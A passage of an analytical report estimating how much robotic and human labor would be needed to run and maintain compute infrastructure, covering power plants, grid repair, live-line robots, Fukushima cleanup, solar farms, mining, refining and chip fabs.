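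### Gas plants and the turbine overhaul

Control software starts a gas turbine, matches the generator to the grid's frequency, adjusts the fuel and air, and shuts the machine down if it vibrates too much. Technicians look after the equipment around the turbine. A job advertisement on Hirebase for a combined-cycle plant includes keeping logs and operating and monitoring systems such as air compressors, water treatment and generator cooling. An AI would need robots mainly to change filters, stop leaks and free stuck valves.

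A small crew can cover a lot of equipment. At Elwood in Illinois, 15 employees covered nine large turbines around the clock in 2017, according to NAES's *Conventional Power Plant Operations*. Combined Cycle Journal's *WattBridge* describes four sites near Houston, with 30 turbines in total, that share roving crews. The operator chose this arrangement because trained technicians were scarce. Robots could also travel between sites, so not every plant would need a full set.

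The biggest job at a gas-fired plant is the major overhaul that a large turbine typically needs after about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years of continuous running. The permanent staff are too few to do it alone, so dozens of contractors work in shifts for about a month.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down and isolate | Turn the rotor slowly while it cools, then lock off the fuel and electricity | Software turns the rotor, people fit the locks |
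| Strip the outside | Remove panels, pipes, sensors and insulation | By hand |
| Remove the combustors | Unbolt the fuel nozzles and burner cans and lift them out | By hand, with hoists |
| Open the casing | Loosen very large bolts and lift off the upper half | By hand, with hydraulic tools and a crane |
| Lift the rotor | Measure the clearances, then raise tens of tonnes without touching the sides | By hand, with a crane |
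| Inspect | Look for cracks, worn coatings and loose generator windings | Robots assist, including crawlers that fit inside the generator |
| Refurbish the blades | Strip, weld and recoat them in a workshop | Robots do much of the coating and some of the welding |
| Rebuild | Fit the blades, close the casing and align the shafts to within hundredths of a millimeter | By hand |
| Test | Check for leaks, restart, measure vibration and add balance weights | Software measures, people add the weights |

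Robots have taken over work that can be done in a fixed workshop cell or that only requires visual inspection. People still take turbines apart and reassemble them by hand. A robot arm with the right tool could probably remove most of the bolts, but some seize after years of heat. A mechanic then has to decide whether to heat the bolt, cut it or drill it out, and do it without damaging a casing that would take months to replace.

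Overhauls are infrequent at any one plant, but a robot company that looked after 500 turbines on a six-year cycle would get plenty of practice, doing about 83 overhauls a year. An AI could also postpone an overhaul and accept lower efficiency for a while, but this is risky because one broken blade can wreck the whole machine. Combined-cycle plants are designed to last 25 to 30 years, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and only continued replacement of parts extends that.

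### Nuclear plants and the refueling outage

EPA estimates the number of utility employees on site at a nuclear plant with

on-site staff = 328 + 0.3235 × capacity in megawatts

A 1,000-megawatt plant would have about 650, close to NEA's estimate. A 300-megawatt plant would have about 425, more than twice as many per megawatt, because 328 of them are fixed regardless of size. The formula comes from large existing plants, so it may not hold for new small reactors.

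Many of these people do no manual work. Licensed operators run the reactor from the control room, and automatic systems can shut it down without them. Others test safety equipment, take water samples, measure radiation, guard the site, plan jobs and keep records. Devanney's *Manning Madness* cites figures from the consultancy Navigant showing that median plant staffing rose from 241 in the late 1970s to 913 in the early 1990s, largely because of new rules after the Three Mile Island accident. Devanney is a nuclear advocate who considers much of this work useless, and some of the increase may be due to larger plants. But an AI could do the planning and paperwork without robots, so the headcount greatly overstates how many robots a reactor would need.

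The physical work peaks every 18 to 24 months, when the plant shuts down for about a month to refuel and brings in roughly a thousand extra workers. The table describes an outage at a pressurized water reactor, the most common type.

| Step | What it involves | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down and cool | Insert the control rods and remove the remaining heat | Operators, with automatic systems |
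| Clear the top of the reactor | Disconnect cables, remove insulation and lift away shielding | By hand, with a crane |
| Loosen the lid | Stretch and loosen about 50 huge studs | Machines assist, people position them |
| Flood and open | Cover the reactor with water as a radiation shield and lift off the lid | People operate a crane |
| Move the fuel | Carry assemblies underwater, replace about a third and rearrange the others | Machines do the moves, people supervise |
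| Inspect the steam generators | Push probes through thousands of narrow tubes | Robots do it once people have installed them |
| Repair everything else | Service pumps, valves, breakers and the steam turbine in thousands of separate jobs | By hand |
| Close and restart | Refit the lid, tighten the studs, test for leaks and raise the power | By hand, with automatic systems |

Radiation gave the nuclear industry a strong reason to automate fuel handling and tube inspection, and the layout made both much easier to automate. Fuel assemblies stand in a fixed grid, and the drawings show the position of every tube. The thousands of repairs elsewhere in the plant are not so regular, and many involve the same seized bolts and worn seals found in a gas plant.

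A robot workforce could not put off refueling a nuclear reactor for long. As the fuel runs down, operators can keep the reactor going for some extra weeks at falling power, but eventually it stops.

### Repairing lines and transformers

The grid already handles some faults by itself. Automatic switches cut off a damaged section of line, try to re-energize it in case a branch has fallen clear, and sometimes reroute power around it.

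When a storm brings down a power line, a crew has to rebuild it. The workers isolate and ground the wires, cut away trees, dig holes and set new poles. They hang the insulators, pull up the wire, splice the broken ends and restore the power. Trucks with drills and booms do the lifting, but people guide the loads and make nearly all the connections. Drones can survey the damage and carry a light rope across a valley for pulling the wire. No utility has publicly shown robots rebuilding a storm-damaged line from start to finish. The mud, fallen trees and tangled wires make this one of the hardest jobs in compute infrastructure.

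Substations are tidier. Technicians there test relays, take oil samples and service the breakers and the switches that adjust a transformer's voltage. Replacing a large transformer is a much bigger job. The crew drains the oil, disconnects the cables, removes the bushings (the insulated terminals) and radiators, and slides out a core and tank that can weigh more than 200 tonnes. A special trailer or railcar brings the new transformer, which workers reassemble, dry under vacuum, fill with oil and test for days. Nobody has automated this sequence. Replacements are uncommon enough that the supply of transformers may be a bigger problem than the labor. Makers have recently needed two years or more to deliver a large one, and Darden alone has eight main transformers.

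### Live-line robots

Robots have made the most progress with work on live distribution lines, which is dangerous for people and consists of a few standard operations. The Chinese company YIJIAHE has been developing robots for this work since 2018. Its machines work in 19 provinces and municipalities and completed more than 80,000 tasks in six years, according to Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026). That is about 37 tasks a day, or about two in each province or municipality. The newest model, introduced in September 2026, finds connection points and plans its own arm movements. It connects and disconnects wires, fits clamps and trims branches. In tests, each task took less than half an hour.

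This is a better record than any data center repair robot has, and it shows that robots can work on wires outdoors. The company's figures don't include failed attempts or how often the crew had to help. Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026) reports a similar deployment on a 10-kilovolt line, with accuracy of about a millimeter, but it doesn't give a success rate either. A crew still has to bring the robot to the right pole and decide what to do there. On Microsoft's automation scale, the system is probably at Level 2 and the single task is probably approaching Level 3.

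China's largest grid company, State Grid, plans to buy 8,500 robots under its 2026 plan for about 6.8 billion yuan, according to 林 (2026) in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*. The plan includes 5,000 four-legged robots and 3,000 two-armed inspection robots, but only 500 humanoids for live-line work. 林 describes live-line work, complex repairs and sudden faults as the industry's technical dividing line, because the robot must control its force precisely amid electrical interference and one wrong movement can damage equipment or injure someone.

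The Japanese utility Kyushu Electric was developing robots to work on live power lines in the 1980s, but people still do most of that work. In 2024 the railway company JR West began using a large truck-mounted robot with a head and two arms to paint supports and trim branches near overhead lines. An operator in the cab sees through its cameras and controls its arms. This gets the job done without workers having to climb, but the robot has almost no autonomy.

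In North America, the contractor Quanta uses a remotely controlled arm to hold live wires out of the way while people replace the pole or insulators. Hydro-Québec's LineScout robot, which people control from the ground, travels along high-voltage lines and crosses obstacles. It is unusual because it can make small repairs as well as inspect the line, such as tightening a loose bolt or clamping a damaged strand.

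### Why finding a fault is easier than fixing it

China Southern Power Grid has a snake-like robot in Kunming that crawls along power lines, gets past obstacles by itself and looks for hazards with cameras and thermal imagers, according to People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026). 林 reports that humanoid and four-legged robots at one of the company's branches in Guangzhou have replaced more than 80% of repetitive manual inspection and identify faults with more than 90% accuracy. Drones also inspect solar farms and transmission lines.

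Accuracy of about 95% can be good enough for a robot that checks insulators. Insulators hang in long strings between a tower and its wires, and a faulty one can eventually bring down the line. *输电线路零值绝缘子智能化诊断机器人制成* (华, 2026) describes a robot that checks a string of 35 on a live 500-kilovolt line in six minutes, with more than 95% accuracy. If it misjudged 5% of insulators, it would make nearly two mistakes per string. It could measure the doubtful ones again in a few minutes, and a false alarm would do little harm. By contrast, a robot that botched 5% of insulator replacements could leave a string broken and put the line out of service, and its errors would compound over the many steps of each job.

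Inspection also varies much less than repair from one piece of equipment to another. A robot can use the same thermal camera to find a hot joint in a breaker, a transformer or a solar connector, without touching any of them. Fixing each joint takes different tools and spare parts, and somebody usually has to switch off the power first. Some problems, such as corrosion under a bolt, may also become visible only after the robot has taken the equipment apart.

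Robots also have less training data for repair than for inspection, which widens the gap between the two. A patrol robot photographs thousands of parts every day, while a particular breaker may need rebuilding once in ten years.

State Grid's Heilongjiang company, a utility in northeastern China, has finished a robot that patrols switchgear by itself and listens for faint electrical discharges, according to 董 (2026), in *国网黑龙江电力 高寒电网“黑科技”亮相世界人工智能大会*. The company's device for physically removing ice from live equipment is still a prototype.

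Better inspection makes repair somewhat easier. If a robot finds a worn bearing a month before it fails, a slow repair robot has a month to replace it. But inspection robots may also find faults that people would have missed, which would add more repairs.

### Fuel debris at Fukushima Daiichi

The cleanup at Fukushima Daiichi, the Japanese nuclear plant where three reactors melted down in March 2011, is a long and well-funded test of remote manipulation. *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026) reports that the reactors contain 880 tons of debris. The debris is melted fuel mixed with the remains of the structures around it. People can't go near it, so the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), has to use machines.

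| Date | What happened, or what Tepco plans |
|---|---|
| 2019 | A probe in Unit 2 touches the debris and can lift some pieces |
| 2021 | The original target date for the first sample passes |
| August 2024 | The first attempt stops because workers have arranged the device's pipes in the wrong order |
| September 2024 | The second attempt stops when the cameras fail |
| November 2024 | A telescoping device retrieves about 0.7 grams |
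| April 2025 | The device retrieves about 0.2 grams more |
| October 2026 | A 22-meter robotic arm enters Unit 2 |
| 2027 | The arm is to collect several grams |
| Fiscal 2037 | Large-scale removal is to begin at Unit 3 |

The 2019 probe could grasp and move some deposits near the bottom of the reactor, but others looked much harder to deal with (Marcus, *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*, 2026). Tepco has removed about 0.9 grams of fuel debris so far (Jiji Press, *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor*, 2026), about a billionth of the total.

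The robotic arm is 22 meters long, according to *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»* (Jin, 2026). It will spend about half a year preparing for its main task. It has to cut away rails and cables with high-pressure water and map the interior before it collects anything.

Japan's government hopes AI will help decommission the Fukushima nuclear plant. It plans to form a group with Tepco, companies and universities by the end of 2026 to develop autonomous robots, according to 김 (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*. Robots under consideration include survey drones and arms that cut up pipes. The economy ministry intends to budget about 400 billion yen for related work.

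Removing intact fuel from the same site is going much better. The storage pool at Unit 2 held 587 spent fuel assemblies and 28 unused ones. Radiation beside the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). At the higher rate, a worker would reach 20 millisieverts, a common yearly limit, in four hours, so operators move the fuel with a remotely controlled crane. By mid-August 2026 they had removed all the unused assemblies and seven of the spent ones, according to Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). Tepco planned to pause in October to check equipment and make storage space, and hoped to finish by the end of fiscal 2028. By 2021 it had removed all 566 assemblies from Unit 3's pool in a similar way.

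The difference is mostly how much the engineers know beforehand. A fuel assembly has a standard shape and a handle, and it stands in a rack. Debris may be loose or fused to the floor, and nobody has seen most of it. Unit 1 is an intermediate case, with 392 intact assemblies in a pool under wreckage from the 2011 explosion. Suzuki (2026), in *Fukushima nuke plant struggles to clear radioactive waste debris*, reports that Tepco must clear the wreckage first and is struggling to find room for the waste.

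Fukushima is weak evidence about ordinary power plants. Radiation damages electronics, the arm has to enter through a narrow opening, and Tepco moves slowly because a spill could harm people. Two of the setbacks were caused by a human assembly error and a camera fault, not poor dexterity. Tepco also designed much of the equipment before the recent advances in robot learning. But 15 years of well-funded work have not produced a machine that can clear an unfamiliar, wrecked space, and a power plant after a fire or a turbine explosion would present some of the same problems.

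### Solar farms

Most solar work is construction. US solar companies had 178,713 jobs in installation and project development in 2024 and 21,833 in operations and maintenance, according to IREC's industry census (2025). SEIA's *Solar Data Cheat Sheet* (2026) lists 279.2 gigawatts of solar capacity, which works out to about 78 maintenance jobs per gigawatt. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the capacity is a year newer than the job count. The estimate also includes rooftop systems, which require more travel per panel.

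The amount of labor a solar-powered AI needed would therefore depend mainly on how often it had to build solar farms. A 100-megawatt data center running around the clock would need about 455 megawatts of panels if the panels averaged 22% of full output, not counting battery losses. At Darden's staffing rate, six people could look after them.

pv magazine USA (2026) cites a projection that the industry needs about 355,000 workers to install 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, or 5,000 to 6,000 per gigawatt. If nearly two thirds of them work in installation and development, as in the census, building the 455-megawatt farm would take about 1,600 worker-years. Replacing it every 30 years would take an average of more than 50 workers a year, and a growing AI population would need more.

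Under the same projection, the industry will be 53,000 workers short, which gives builders a strong reason to buy robots. The most mature robots drive the steel piles that hold up solar panels. The job suits a machine because it is repetitive and satellite positioning gives the location of every pile. Built Robotics' 72-ton machines are helping to build solar capacity for Meta's Hyperion data center, according to *Meta’s Largest Data Center Project Is Bringing in 72-Ton Robots* (Ticong, 2026).

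Robots are starting to install solar panels. The Spanish company Matrix Renewables is using Terabase's automated platform on part of a 457-megawatt project in Texas (*Spanish IPP deploys automated solar installation platform at 457 MW Texas project*, 2026), and a Chinese robot is working on a large plant in Algeria (*AI-powered 9-ton tracked robot for large-scale PV construction*, 2026). The robotics company Gritt has agreements with two big American contractors, Burns & McDonnell (Ojha, 2026, *Burns & McDonnell, Gritt partner on AI-powered solar construction*) and MasTec (Thibault, 2026, *MasTec partners to deploy physical AI on renewables projects*). These are mostly announcements by companies with something to sell, and they don't establish how many workers a robot-built solar farm still needs. People still do most of the trenching, wiring and testing. Darden also required a high-voltage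 substation and 15 miles of transmission line.

Once a solar farm is running, much of the supervision is remote. When hail is coming, the solar plant operator NovaSource tilts panels into a safer position from a control center staffed day and night. Technicians on site stay in constant contact with such centers and send drones along the fence lines, according to Energy Jobline (2025). They are also responsible for the panels, batteries and power electronics.

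Inverters, which turn the solar panels' direct current into alternating current, cause many of the repairs. A technician has to isolate the unit, wait for stored charge to drain, and then replace a fan, circuit board or power module. Connectors also burn out and animals chew cables. A drone can find this damage, but the wire still needs splicing. The batteries' cooling systems need work too, and technicians occasionally have to replace heavy battery modules.

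Cleaning solar panels is closer to full automation, because brushes can travel along the rows by themselves, though someone has to maintain the brushes. Renewable Energy Magazine's *TrinaTracker launches Buildex and Aurora robots for automated PV construction and O&M* (2026) describes two new robots, one for installing panels and one for upkeep. If an installation robot can also remove a broken panel, it could help after a hailstorm, but twisted frames and torn wiring would be harder to fix.

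A solar farm suits an AI with poor repair robots because each failure removes only a small part of its output. If each inverter serves 4 megawatts, Darden has nearly 300 of them. If 5% failed each year and none were repaired, 77% would still work after five years. A gas plant might lose half its output or more in a day if one turbine were damaged.

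## Mining and refining raw materials

Solar farms burn no fuel, but their replacement panels and cables require silicon, aluminum and copper, as do new servers and robots. Some of the mines that supply these materials no longer have truck drivers but still employ mechanics, tire fitters and blasting crews.

### The materials, and copper from rock to wire

| Material | Main uses in compute infrastructure | Where it comes from |
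|---|---|---|
| High-purity quartz | Crucibles for melting the silicon that becomes wafers | A few unusually pure deposits |
| Copper | Cables, transformers, motors | Large open pits and underground mines |
| Aluminum | Heat sinks, panel frames, overhead power lines | Bauxite, which takes a chemical refinery and then an electric smelter |
| Rare earths | Magnets in robot motors, fans and hard drives | Ores that need long chemical separation, mostly in China |
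| Gallium | Lasers in optical transceivers, efficient power chips | A by-product of aluminum refining, mostly in China |
| Fuel | Gas, coal and nuclear power plants | Gas fields, coal mines and uranium mines |

Copper takes an enormous amount of digging because the ore contains so little of it:

tonnes of ore per tonne of copper = 1 / (grade × share recovered)

Producing one tonne of copper takes about 235 tonnes of ore if the ore is 0.5% copper and 85% of that copper is recovered. The copper industry often estimates that a data center contains 27 tonnes of copper per megawatt. By that estimate, a 100-megawatt site would contain 2,700 tonnes of copper, which would take about 635,000 tonnes of ore to produce.

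| Stage | What machines do | What people still do by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Drill and blast | Drill rows of holes and pump in explosives | Place and connect detonators, check for misfires |
| Load and haul | Dig up the broken rock and carry it to the crusher | Change tires, refuel, replace worn shovel teeth |
| Crush | Break boulders into smaller pieces | Clear jams, replace steel liners |
| Grind | Tumble the ore with water and steel balls until it is like fine sand | Replace liners, rebuild pumps, patch pipes |
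| Float | Lift the copper minerals out on bubbles, as a concentrate of 25–30% copper | Unblock pipes, service pumps, take samples |
| Smelt | Remove the sulfur and iron, then cast slabs of about 99% copper | Open and plug the furnace, clear hardened metal, replace the brick lining |
| Refine | Use electric current to deposit 99.99% pure copper on plates | Find short circuits, replace damaged plates, clean the tanks |
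| Make wire | Melt the copper, roll it into rod and pull it through dies | Thread the rod, change dies, rejoin breaks |

### Driverless trucks, trains and loaders

The number of driverless haul trucks has nearly tripled in two years. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) provides the 2026 figures below, and Mining Technology published the firm's counts for the two earlier years.

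| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Everywhere else | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

A 2025 forecast predicted close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030, and the count passed that within a year. Nearly all the growth was in China. The fleet in the rest of the world grew only 6% in the latest year. The counts are rough. GlobalData includes trucks that are only ready for autonomous driving, and Xinhua's *Smart technologies power high-quality development of China's mining industry* (2026) reports more than 4,000 trucks in China by the end of 2025, which is higher than GlobalData's figure for China seven months later.

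Mining still relies mostly on drivers, and trucks are its most automated part. Robarts (2025) reports in *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* that 4.2% of trucks, surface drills and underground loaders are autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely driven, up from less than 1% in 2020. Ten mines have 30% of these machines.

Those few mines move huge amounts of rock. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, 78 trucks converted to run without drivers have carried more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Their control center is in Perth, about 1,100 kilometers away, according to the automation supplier, Epiroc (2025). Komatsu's driverless trucks have moved more than 11.5 billion tonnes at mines worldwide, according to Pitts (2026).

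Rio Tinto also runs driverless ore trains in Western Australia's Pilbara region, with about 200 locomotives on more than 1,700 kilometers of track. Staff at a center in Perth, 1,500 kilometers away, monitor the trains and coordinate the company's autonomous trucks and drills. In underground mines, autonomous loaders scoop up blasted rock and carry it through tunnels while an operator supervises from the surface. AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute, reported in 2025 that the equipment maker Sandvik had delivered more than 1,000 autonomous mining units. One of Sandvik's best-known sites is El Teniente, a giant copper mine in Chile.

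On Microsoft's automation scale, the best truck and train fleets are at Level 3 for driving. They seem to be safe. *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) cites an analysis of BHP's Jimblebar mine in which truck incidents fell by more than 90% over the four years spanning the switch to driverless haulage. The savings are less certain. Mining Monthly (2026) reports that the coal company Whitehaven had expected more from its driverless trucks at the Daunia mine.

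### Who still works at an automated mine

According to Freeport-McMoRan's *Bagdad Autonomous Haulage Passes 50-million-Ton Mark* (2026), the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona has 33 driverless trucks, the largest such fleet in North America. The company had to change the mine to suit them. It built a command center, along with two tunnels that let ordinary vehicles bypass the driverless zone, according to its *Infrastructure Improvements Nearing Completion for Bagdad Autonomous Project* (2025). Everyone who drives in the pit had to train for encounters with the trucks, partly in a simulator built from footage of the mine.

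Bagdad's superintendent for autonomous mining says controllers, pit technicians and "builders" are critical to keeping the system running. The technicians' duties include fueling and inspecting the trucks, switching them between modes, replacing data loggers, performing master resets and escorting people through the driverless zone, according to Freeport-McMoRan's job advertisement *Autonomous Mining Pit Technician I*. Each reset is an intervention, and without fueling the whole fleet would stop within a day or so.

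Freeport doesn't give the mine's headcount before and after the change, but a truck that runs around the clock needs four or five drivers to cover every shift, so 33 driverless trucks would replace about 150 drivers. Suppose a mine with 1,000 workers cut those 150 jobs and hired 40 controllers and technicians. Its staff would shrink by 11%, leaving 890 people. If output also rose by 20%, the middle of the range of productivity gains that Robarts says miners usually report, labor per ton would fall by about 26%.

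Figures for the whole industry also suggest a modest effect so far. *How autonomous vehicle fleets are reshaping Australia's mining workforce* (Evans) cites a projection that the number of truck drivers, welders and flame cutters in Australia will fall by more than 10% by 2028. MINE reported in April 2026 that demand for workers at remote sites was still growing. China classes 1,066 coal mines, with more than 65% of the country's coal capacity, as "intelligent", but mines with this label can still have people working underground. *China to accelerate AI, robot use in high-risk coal mines* (Zhang, 2026) describes a government plan that still calls for robots to replace people in hazardous posts.

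### Why driving came first

Evans explains that trucks repeat the same routes in a controlled environment, while drilling, blasting and maintenance are less predictable. Mine owners can also keep other traffic away, which Waymo can't do on city streets.

Tasks that are done often are also easier to automate, because developers get more chances to try improvements. At about 240 tons a load, Bagdad's 50 million tons took roughly 200,000 trips in little more than a year. By contrast, a site replaces the liners of a grinding mill, the thick steel plates that protect the drum from the rock inside, only two or three times a year. *Mill relining automation* (2024) gives this low frequency as the main reason that automating the job was such a large undertaking. Each hour of delay during relining can also cost a big copper mine $80,000 to $200,000 in lost production.

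Changing tires is frequent, heavy and dangerous work. A large haul truck has six tires, each up to four meters tall and weighing several tonnes. If a tire lasts a year, Roy Hill's fleet needs about nine replacements a week. SafetyLine's *Reportable incidents* describes two fitters who had raised a truck on a pair of hydraulic jacks, each rated for 181 tonnes. They were removing its last rear left tire when the truck shifted, crushed one jack and knocked over the other. A robot could use the same jacks and tire handler, but it would have to detect when the truck starts to lean.

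Inspection is again more automated than repair. According to Polity (2026), automated stations can scan tires as trucks pass, but a monitoring team still reviews every scan and phones the mine if a tire looks close to catching fire.

Conveyor belts run for kilometers on thousands of rollers. When a roller seizes, friction can damage the belt or start a fire, so a crew has to stop the belt, lift it and replace the roller. Mending a torn belt takes longer because workers have to cut back its layers, overlap the ends and bond them under a heated press for several hours.

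Blockages are harder to plan for. An operator can break a boulder in the crusher with a remote-controlled hydraulic hammer, but wet clay packed into a chute may need a person with a water jet and a steel bar. A robot doing that job would have to decide where to push and move clear before several tonnes of rock came loose.

Underground crews also have to keep the roof from collapsing. After a blast, they knock down loose rock, drill long bolts into the roof and often pin steel mesh across it. Machines do much of the drilling and lifting, while people load materials and judge which rock is safe. In some coal mines, rows of hydraulic supports already move forward automatically behind the cutting machine. Hard-rock tunnels are less regular, and Li Binghao of the University of New South Wales told Evans he expects underground mines to remain semi-autonomous for the foreseeable future.

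### Robots that reline mills and load explosives

Mill relining has the best published results. A crew drives out the bolts, removes the worn liners, clears debris and lifts new liners into place. Traditionally some of them work inside the drum, close to heavy machinery and under suspended loads. The relining company Russell Mineral Equipment's *Automation moves mill reline crews out of harm's way* (2024) reports results from an Indonesian site where automating the removal stage cut the time to replace liners by 29%. The crew was also 32% smaller. Together, those figures imply

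0.71 × 0.68 = 0.48

or about half the previous labor per liner. The mine moved the spare workers to other shutdown jobs.

These numbers come from the vendor, but its customer is also pleased. InvestMETS's *Freeport says RME 'engineering the risk' out of vital maintenance task* quotes Freeport as saying it has "largely removed" its crew from inside the mill. Mines had used the vendor's technology for more than 30 relinings by 2024. The system probably rates Level 2, since people still operate much of the equipment from outside. It is built for one kind of job and couldn't, for example, clear a blocked chute.

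Explosive charging is at an earlier stage. ABB's *Automated robot charger pilot solution for remote blasting of rock face* describes a robot that the company tested a kilometer underground at Boliden's Garpenberg mine in Sweden. The detonator goes into a small starter charge on the end of a hose. The robot finds the drilled hole, pushes the hose to the bottom and pumps in explosive as it pulls the hose out, then moves to the next hole. When the robot won an industry safety award in 2024, ABB still called it a technology demonstrator. ABB also called charging one of the "few manual processes left in mining", although the maintenance described above suggests that many remain.

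Open-pit mines have started buying such machines. Newmont is deploying a battery-powered robot from Jevons Robotics to load explosives near high rock walls, where falling rock endangers people. Mining Monthly's *Newmont deploying Jevons' explosives robot* reported in February 2026 that this was only the maker's second commercial deployment. Neither ABB's robot nor Newmont's has a published rate of failed holes. This rate matters because a charge that doesn't go off leaves live explosives in the rock that the loaders dig up next.

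Electric trucks could remove one of the pit technicians' jobs. ABB's *Mining vehicles charge ahead* (2025) presents a robot arm that finds a truck's charging socket and plugs in a megawatt-class connector without human help. The arm is another demonstrator, but its task is the same each time and the owner can standardize the socket. Automated road repair is less advanced. Freeport-McMoRan's *America at 250* (2026) describes machines that would fix haul roads after trucks detect damage, but only as a future possibility.

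### Smelters and refineries

Operators already run most of the chemistry in smelters and refineries from control rooms. Most of the manual work involves hot metal, corrosive liquids and worn equipment. At a copper smelter, workers open a hole in the furnace to let the metal out and then plug the hole, often with machines they drive or control remotely. They also clear hardened metal from the channels it flows through, and every few years a large crew replaces the furnace's brick lining.

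Copper refining is easier to automate because it handles thousands of nearly identical plates. According to the same February 2026 Mining Monthly page, BHP's project to automate cathode stripping (peeling the finished copper off the plates it formed on) is "paying dividends". A robot can strip the plates in one fixed place and set aside any that stick. Finding and fixing a leaking acid pipe is more like power plant maintenance.

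In aluminum smelters, overhead machines, usually operated by people, replace the carbon blocks that carry current into each pot of molten metal. If the power fails for more than a few hours, the metal can freeze and ruin the pots. An AI that took a month to repair a substation might then have to rebuild the smelter too. Rare earth refineries can stop more safely, but they pass liquids through hundreds of similar mixing tanks, with a great many pumps, valves and seals to maintain.

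### Does every remote site need its own hands?

In the debate, Cotra and Lee discussed logging, replacing fiber on telephone poles and connecting cables in crawl spaces, as well as Lee's example of the mine in Chile. Lee argued that such jobs are too spread out for one central group of workers to cover, even if each site needs people for only 1% of the work.

Controllers in Perth can redirect a train serving driverless mines 1,500 kilometers away, but they can't weld a cracked rail remotely. Monash University's *Monash Institute of Railway Technology and Rio Tinto sign railway research* lists rail welding among the research subjects for Rio Tinto's automated network.

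The distances add fewer robots than one might expect. Each site needs enough robots for its workload, or a minimum crew if that is larger:

total robots = sum over all sites of max(workload / output per robot, minimum crew)

If 1,000 sites had so little work that each needed only a minimum crew of 50 robots, they would need 50,000 in total. That fleet would be large by 2026 standards but small compared with the tens of millions of workers in Lee's estimate. Busy sites would account for most of the robots and would need them regardless of where the sites were located.

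Some robot crews can also travel between sites, as relining contractors already do. If a relining takes five days and the journey another five, one crew could do 36 a year, enough for about 14 sites that each need two or three. A travelling crew would arrive too late for a breakdown that stops the mine immediately, such as a torn conveyor. The AI would need robots nearby or a stockpile of ore to keep the plant running, or it would have to accept losing a week of production.

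An AI might not need so many mines. The copper for the 100-megawatt data center took 635,000 tonnes of ore. Even if Bagdad's trucks also had to move an equal amount of waste rock, they could move it all in less than two weeks. A small AI population could therefore get all its copper from one mine, but it would lose its whole copper supply if that mine flooded. It would also still need separate sites for quartz, bauxite and other raw materials.

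The number of sites therefore matters less than the variety of problems at them. Moving all production to a single mine won't help if robots can't do the last 1% of the work there. Once robots can do that work at one mine, software can spread the skill to every other mine at once, though each would still need spare parts. Lee's argument is strongest if the last 1% differs from site to site because the rock, machines and improvised repairs differ. The mining evidence doesn't yet support Cotra's hope for general-purpose robots, because the successful machines each do one job and owners often rebuild the site around them.

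### Recycling, stockpiles and a shorter list of materials

An AI could put off much of this mining by using metal that people have already refined. Buildings, vehicles and power grids contain several hundred million tonnes of copper, which is well over ten years of mine output. Taking a building apart for scrap is easier for a robot than repairing it, since it doesn't matter if parts break and a shredder can do much of the work. Recycling replaces the mine and the grinding mill, but the scrap still has to go through a furnace and usually a refinery.

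Recycling an AI's own equipment works much better for maintaining a population than for expanding it. If the AI has *S* tonnes of copper in use, its stock grows by a share *g* each year, a share *d* wears out, and recycling recovers a share *r* of that, then

new copper needed per year = S × [g + d × (1 − r)]

If a population of machines contains 2,700 tonnes of copper, 5% of it wears out each year, and 90% of the worn-out copper is recovered, keeping the population constant requires 13.5 tonnes of new copper a year. Growing it by 20% a year requires about 550 tonnes, 41 times as much. Old buildings could supply that for a long time, but an AI that kept growing would eventually have to mine copper.

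Stockpiles suit materials that the AI uses in small amounts. The world produces on the order of 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, which would fit in a few dozen shipping containers. Coal is harder to stockpile because a one-gigawatt plant burns roughly 10,000 tonnes a day. Solar power would eliminate the need for fuel but require more panels, batteries and land.

Other substitutions are possible with some loss of performance. Aluminum can replace copper in many power cables, and motors can work without rare earth magnets if they can be larger or less efficient. High-purity quartz is harder to do without, because molten silicon slowly dissolves the quartz crucibles that hold it, so they soon need replacing. But quartz sand keeps indefinitely, so a large enough stockpile could postpone the need for a quartz mine by years.

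## Operating and maintaining chip fabs

A silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months in an advanced fab, and people touch it in almost none of them. Machines repeatedly coat the wafer, print patterns on it, etch them, add material and polish the surface to build up billions of transistors and their wiring. Most of the manual work is looking after those machines.

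### From pod to process chamber

Wafers travel in sealed plastic pods that hold up to 25. Small vehicles on ceiling rails carry the pods around the fab and lower them onto each machine's loading port, where a robot arm takes out one wafer at a time and passes it into a process chamber. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, reports that this system has replaced most manual handling in its fabs for 12-inch wafers, the size that advanced chips use. In its older fabs, which process 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, TSMC has brought in collaborative robot arms (cobots), which can work near people, to take over some of the lifting.

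Software decides where each pod goes. TSMC has built AI into this scheduling system and extended the overhead transport to connect separate areas of its fabs. TSMC also uses machine learning to spot failing equipment, inspect wafers for defects and estimate measurements from a machine's sensor readings instead of measuring every wafer.

Much of the fine-tuning is automatic too. After measuring a wafer, a typical controller corrects the machine for the next one:

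next setting = current setting − g × (result − target) / s

Here *s* is how much the result changes when the setting changes by one unit, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that keeps the controller from overcorrecting. Suppose an extra second of etching makes a trench 1 nanometer deeper, and the last trench came out 2 nanometers too deep. With *g* at 0.5, the controller shortens the next etch by one second.

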